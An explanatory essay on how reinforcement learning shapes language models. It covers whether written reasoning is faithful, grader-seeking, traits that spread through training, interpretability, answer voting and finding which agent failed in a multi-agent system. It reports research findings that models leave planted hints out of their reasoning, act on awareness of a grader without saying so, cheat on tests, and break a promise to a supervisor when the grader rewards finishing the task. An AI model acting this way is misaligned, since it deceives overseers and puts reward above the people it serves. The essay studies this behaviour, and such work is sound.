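Unlike AlphaZero, which could only show the grandmasters its moves, a language model can write out reasons before it answers, and people who use AI assistants often read that text as an explanation. These assistants are policies because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, and many are also ensembles because they combine several answers or several models to produce one result.

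### Rewarding the finished answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the whole response is a trajectory. For a math problem, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. For an essay or a conversation, the reward often comes from another model trained to predict which responses people would approve of. Researchers call whatever assigns the reward a grader.

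In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares the results. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the score for response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the response's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

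In the basic version of reinforcement learning for language models, every token in a response gets the same score. If a response reaches the right answer despite a false step, training reinforces that step along with the rest. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* points out that a response can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and training has to identify which of them led to the reward. In the Go program AlphaGo, by contrast, the search suggests a better action at every move.

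The reward also does not determine what the model learns to pursue. The model might solve the problem, follow a clue in the question, or guess what the grader checks. All three earn the same reward when they lead to the same answer, just as heading for the exit and heading for the top right corner did in the training mazes.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hoped that written reasoning would let people "read the mind" of a model, if the reasoning was faithful and legible. A comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes the announcement.

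Unlike a saliency map or a surrogate tree, written reasoning can help cause a model's answer, because the model produces the reasoning first and then uses it as input. But the model may also settle on an answer internally and write reasoning that has no effect on it. One way to check is to alter the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after researchers add a serious mistake, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

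Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a different test in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently influenced those answers, so a complete account would mention it. A model that switched on 200 questions and mentioned the hint on 50 of them would have a mention rate of 25 percent.

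That was in fact the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over six kinds of hint, and the average for DeepSeek R1 was 39 percent. Further reinforcement learning on right answers raised the rate at first, but the rate then leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in five of six such settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of cases. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) emphasizes that nobody had trained these models to hide anything from a monitor. The reward depended only on the answer, so it gave them no reason to mention the hint.

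Both models are now old. More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that did not include safety training. On tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of transcripts they took such an action without openly reasoning about the grader.

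For more recent models, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. This figure is a share of all sampled episodes, so it is not comparable with the 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which covers only answers that a hint had changed. The finding shows that written reasoning can still leave out something the network represents.

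One remedy is to reward faithfulness directly. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried this with a model that chooses actions and can also abstain. The reward measured how strongly the model's decisions depended on its reasoning, which the researchers tested by altering the text. Neither faithfulness nor the rewarded quantity measurably improved. One problem is that altering the text also changes its format, so a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, so comparing single runs could easily have been misleading.

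### What incomplete reasoning can still show

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test treats an omission as a false explanation. Suppose a hint draws a model's attention to answer C, and the model then writes out the evidence for C and chooses C because of it. The text helped produce the answer, even though it doesn't mention the hint. The paper used small Llama and Gemma models and counted only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

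Written reasoning is more likely to explain a model's answer when the problem is hard. A model can pick up a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out intermediate results to multiply two long numbers. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes work in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when a problem required more computation, and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason. Large models without that training often gave answers that didn't depend on the reasoning they had written.

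The lower rate of hint mentions on Anthropic's harder questions seems to conflict with this, but a planted hint makes a hard question easy because the model no longer has to work out the answer. The test therefore measures written reasoning when the model needs it least. It is still a fair test of whether an irrelevant opinion swayed the answer.

Whether incomplete reasoning is enough depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. A mathematician can check every step of a written proof without knowing how the model thought of it, but someone who suspects that a model favors the user's opinion needs the kind of information that models tend to leave out. *Lie to Me* cites research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what matters from the text. A model can score well on faithfulness and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

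### Whether the model serves its grader or its users

Højmark and colleagues used behavior, rather than written reasoning, to determine what a model pursues. A model that aims for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader rewarded something different from what users wanted.

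They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each side preferred, not how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate them. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader prefers, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes, the measure is

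gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model leans toward the grader. The grader's and users' tastes must conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers used training documents instead of instructions in the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd instruction or recognize it as a test.

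To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favored the grader. Changes between versions of one model are therefore more informative than a single gap.

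They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same training run. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions leaned more toward the grader, whether it was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

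A second experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
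|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version would have looked honest if tested only under the second belief. The result is strong evidence that its honesty there depended on what it thought its grader wanted. The result does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because these versions had no safety training. The documents also described situations much like the test and may have made honesty more prominent in general. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than before they read any documents.

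Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the style its grader prefers. A gpt-oss-120b model trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted toward that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, found that a Claude model trained on tasks it could cheat at pursued reward when a grader was apparent but otherwise seemed well behaved.

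### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

Soubki and colleagues explain how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. Let s be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if not, and let ω be the response's new probability after a training step divided by its old one. For a trait that anyone can recognize from the text, the change in its frequency T is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) = average(ω × s) − average(s)

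This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance is positive when training favors responses that have the trait, whatever the reason.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses are right, and 80 percent of the right ones are long, compared with 20 percent of the wrong ones. A training step multiplies the probability of each right response by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. The share of long responses rises from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56, although the grade did not depend on length. If right and wrong responses had been equally likely to be long, the share would not have changed.

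The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then measured how strongly incorrect suggestions influenced the model.

| Suggestions that were right in training | Effect of wrong suggestions afterwards |
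|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | Close to none |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost all of them |
| No suggestions | Close to none |

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is a useful shortcut for a model that is poor at arithmetic. The grader was never wrong in this experiment. The model learned to defer to people because deferring usually gave the right answer in training.

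The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. For a trait that is fixed by the text, the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly confirms that the researchers sampled enough responses. They acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes between two points in training but doesn't forecast later changes. It also doesn't explain why a trait is correlated with success.

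In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Variety could have this effect because a habit that works for only one kind of task gets less reinforcement as the number of kinds grows. If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, such a habit gets about 1,000 steps of reinforcement, but if they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can gain from all 10,000 steps in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant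 by the end of training even when it is very rare at the start.

This is inconvenient for developers because adding more varied tasks is also the usual way to stop a model from using a bad shortcut. But useful traits can spread too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI added a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating and deception in other areas. However, the benchmarks measure behavior, and a model that had learned what graders like would probably do well on them too.

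### What researchers can read inside these models

Linear probes, which found planned routes in the Sokoban network, can also find representations of grading in a language model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently when they are easier to cheat at. Both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders became sharper during training. When researchers shifted the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. As with the Sokoban plans, this is evidence that the model uses the information.

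Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning a large dictionary of features and describing each state of the network as a combination of a few of them. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features from a dictionary of 32,768 while a model learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that were more active in right answers at the start of training generally became more common, and those more active in wrong answers became rarer. The researchers did not need to know what the features meant, so the experiment is evidence that they can track internal changes but not that they can interpret them.

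Researchers disagree about which unit of a language model to interpret. Many turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons do not. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in which about 90 percent of neurons seemed to have one main function, while 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this is true of other models, understanding a whole network may be much more practical than it seemed, though Africa calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

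An explanation of a model partway through reinforcement learning may also not hold for the finished model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that the ranking of a model's most important features kept shifting throughout reinforcement learning, but settled early when the model learned from examples.

These tools can detect that a model represents its grader, and can sometimes change what the model does, but they can't yet list the reasons for a long answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the "interpretability gap" as the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

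### Voting over sampled answers

A language model chooses tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question in several ways. Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples many responses and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Responses that reach the right answer through different reasoning all count toward that answer, while mistaken responses are often spread over many wrong ones.

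When a language model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen, all the votes come from one model, whereas the trees in a random forest learn from different samples of the data. Generating more answers therefore shows more accurately which answer the model favors, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, voting makes the error more likely, as it does in any ensemble whose models are usually wrong.

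Voting also separates the answer from its reasons. Suppose someone asks whether a tenant has to pay for a damaged floor, and a program samples five responses:

| Responses | Did the tenant cause the damage? | Does the lease charge tenants for wear? | Must the tenant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | No | No | No |

The answer "yes" wins by three votes to two, but the responses that support it contradict each other. Two say the tenant caused the damage, and one says the tenant did not. Of all five responses, three conclude that the tenant did not cause the damage, and four that the lease does not charge for wear. Someone who took the majority view on both questions would conclude that the tenant does not have to pay.

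If the assistant shows the user only response 1, its explanation may be faithful to that response but not to the vote. To explain the vote faithfully, it would have to tell the user that three of five attempts reached this answer, for two conflicting reasons. This would be more useful to the tenant because it shows that the case depends on who caused the damage. In arithmetic, by contrast, two different methods that reach the same answer are often both valid, and their agreement is a good sign that the answer is correct.

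### Finding the agent that failed

Language models can also work together, with one agent planning, another searching the web and a third writing code. Each agent's output becomes part of the next one's input, so an early mistake can spread through dozens of steps. Finding the cause of a failure takes a lot of work, even though the complete log is in plain language.

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 such systems and had people label the agent and step responsible for each failure. They define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that made the earliest such error is held responsible. If the search agent finds an outdated price and the writing agent copies it into a report, the search agent is responsible for the failure.

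They then tested three ways for a language model to find the error. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half contains the mistake. For a log of 64 steps, the first method takes one query, the second up to 64, and the third six.

The best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5 percent of cases, but the step where the error occurred in only 14.2 percent. Models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log one step at a time. A wrong step can look reasonable until its consequences appear, which may be why even a model that has the whole log has trouble finding it.

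Later in 2025, Chenyang Zhu and colleagues introduced RAFFLES, in which one model proposes where the fault lies, others check its reasoning, and the process repeats. RAFFLES named both the right agent and step in over 43 percent of failures in automatically generated teams, compared with a previous best of 16.6 percent. For teams designed by people, the rate rose from 8.8 to over 20 percent. The models in these tests are much less capable than current ones, so a developer could probably achieve higher scores today.

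The definition has a difficulty that a better model would not remove. Suppose the search agent finds an outdated price and the coding agent makes an error in the tax calculation. Correcting either mistake alone would leave the report wrong, so by the definition neither is decisive. If a checking agent could have caught both mistakes but missed them, correcting that one oversight would have saved the report. Only the checker's oversight would then be decisive under the definition, although the people who run the team would also want to know about the other two agents' mistakes.
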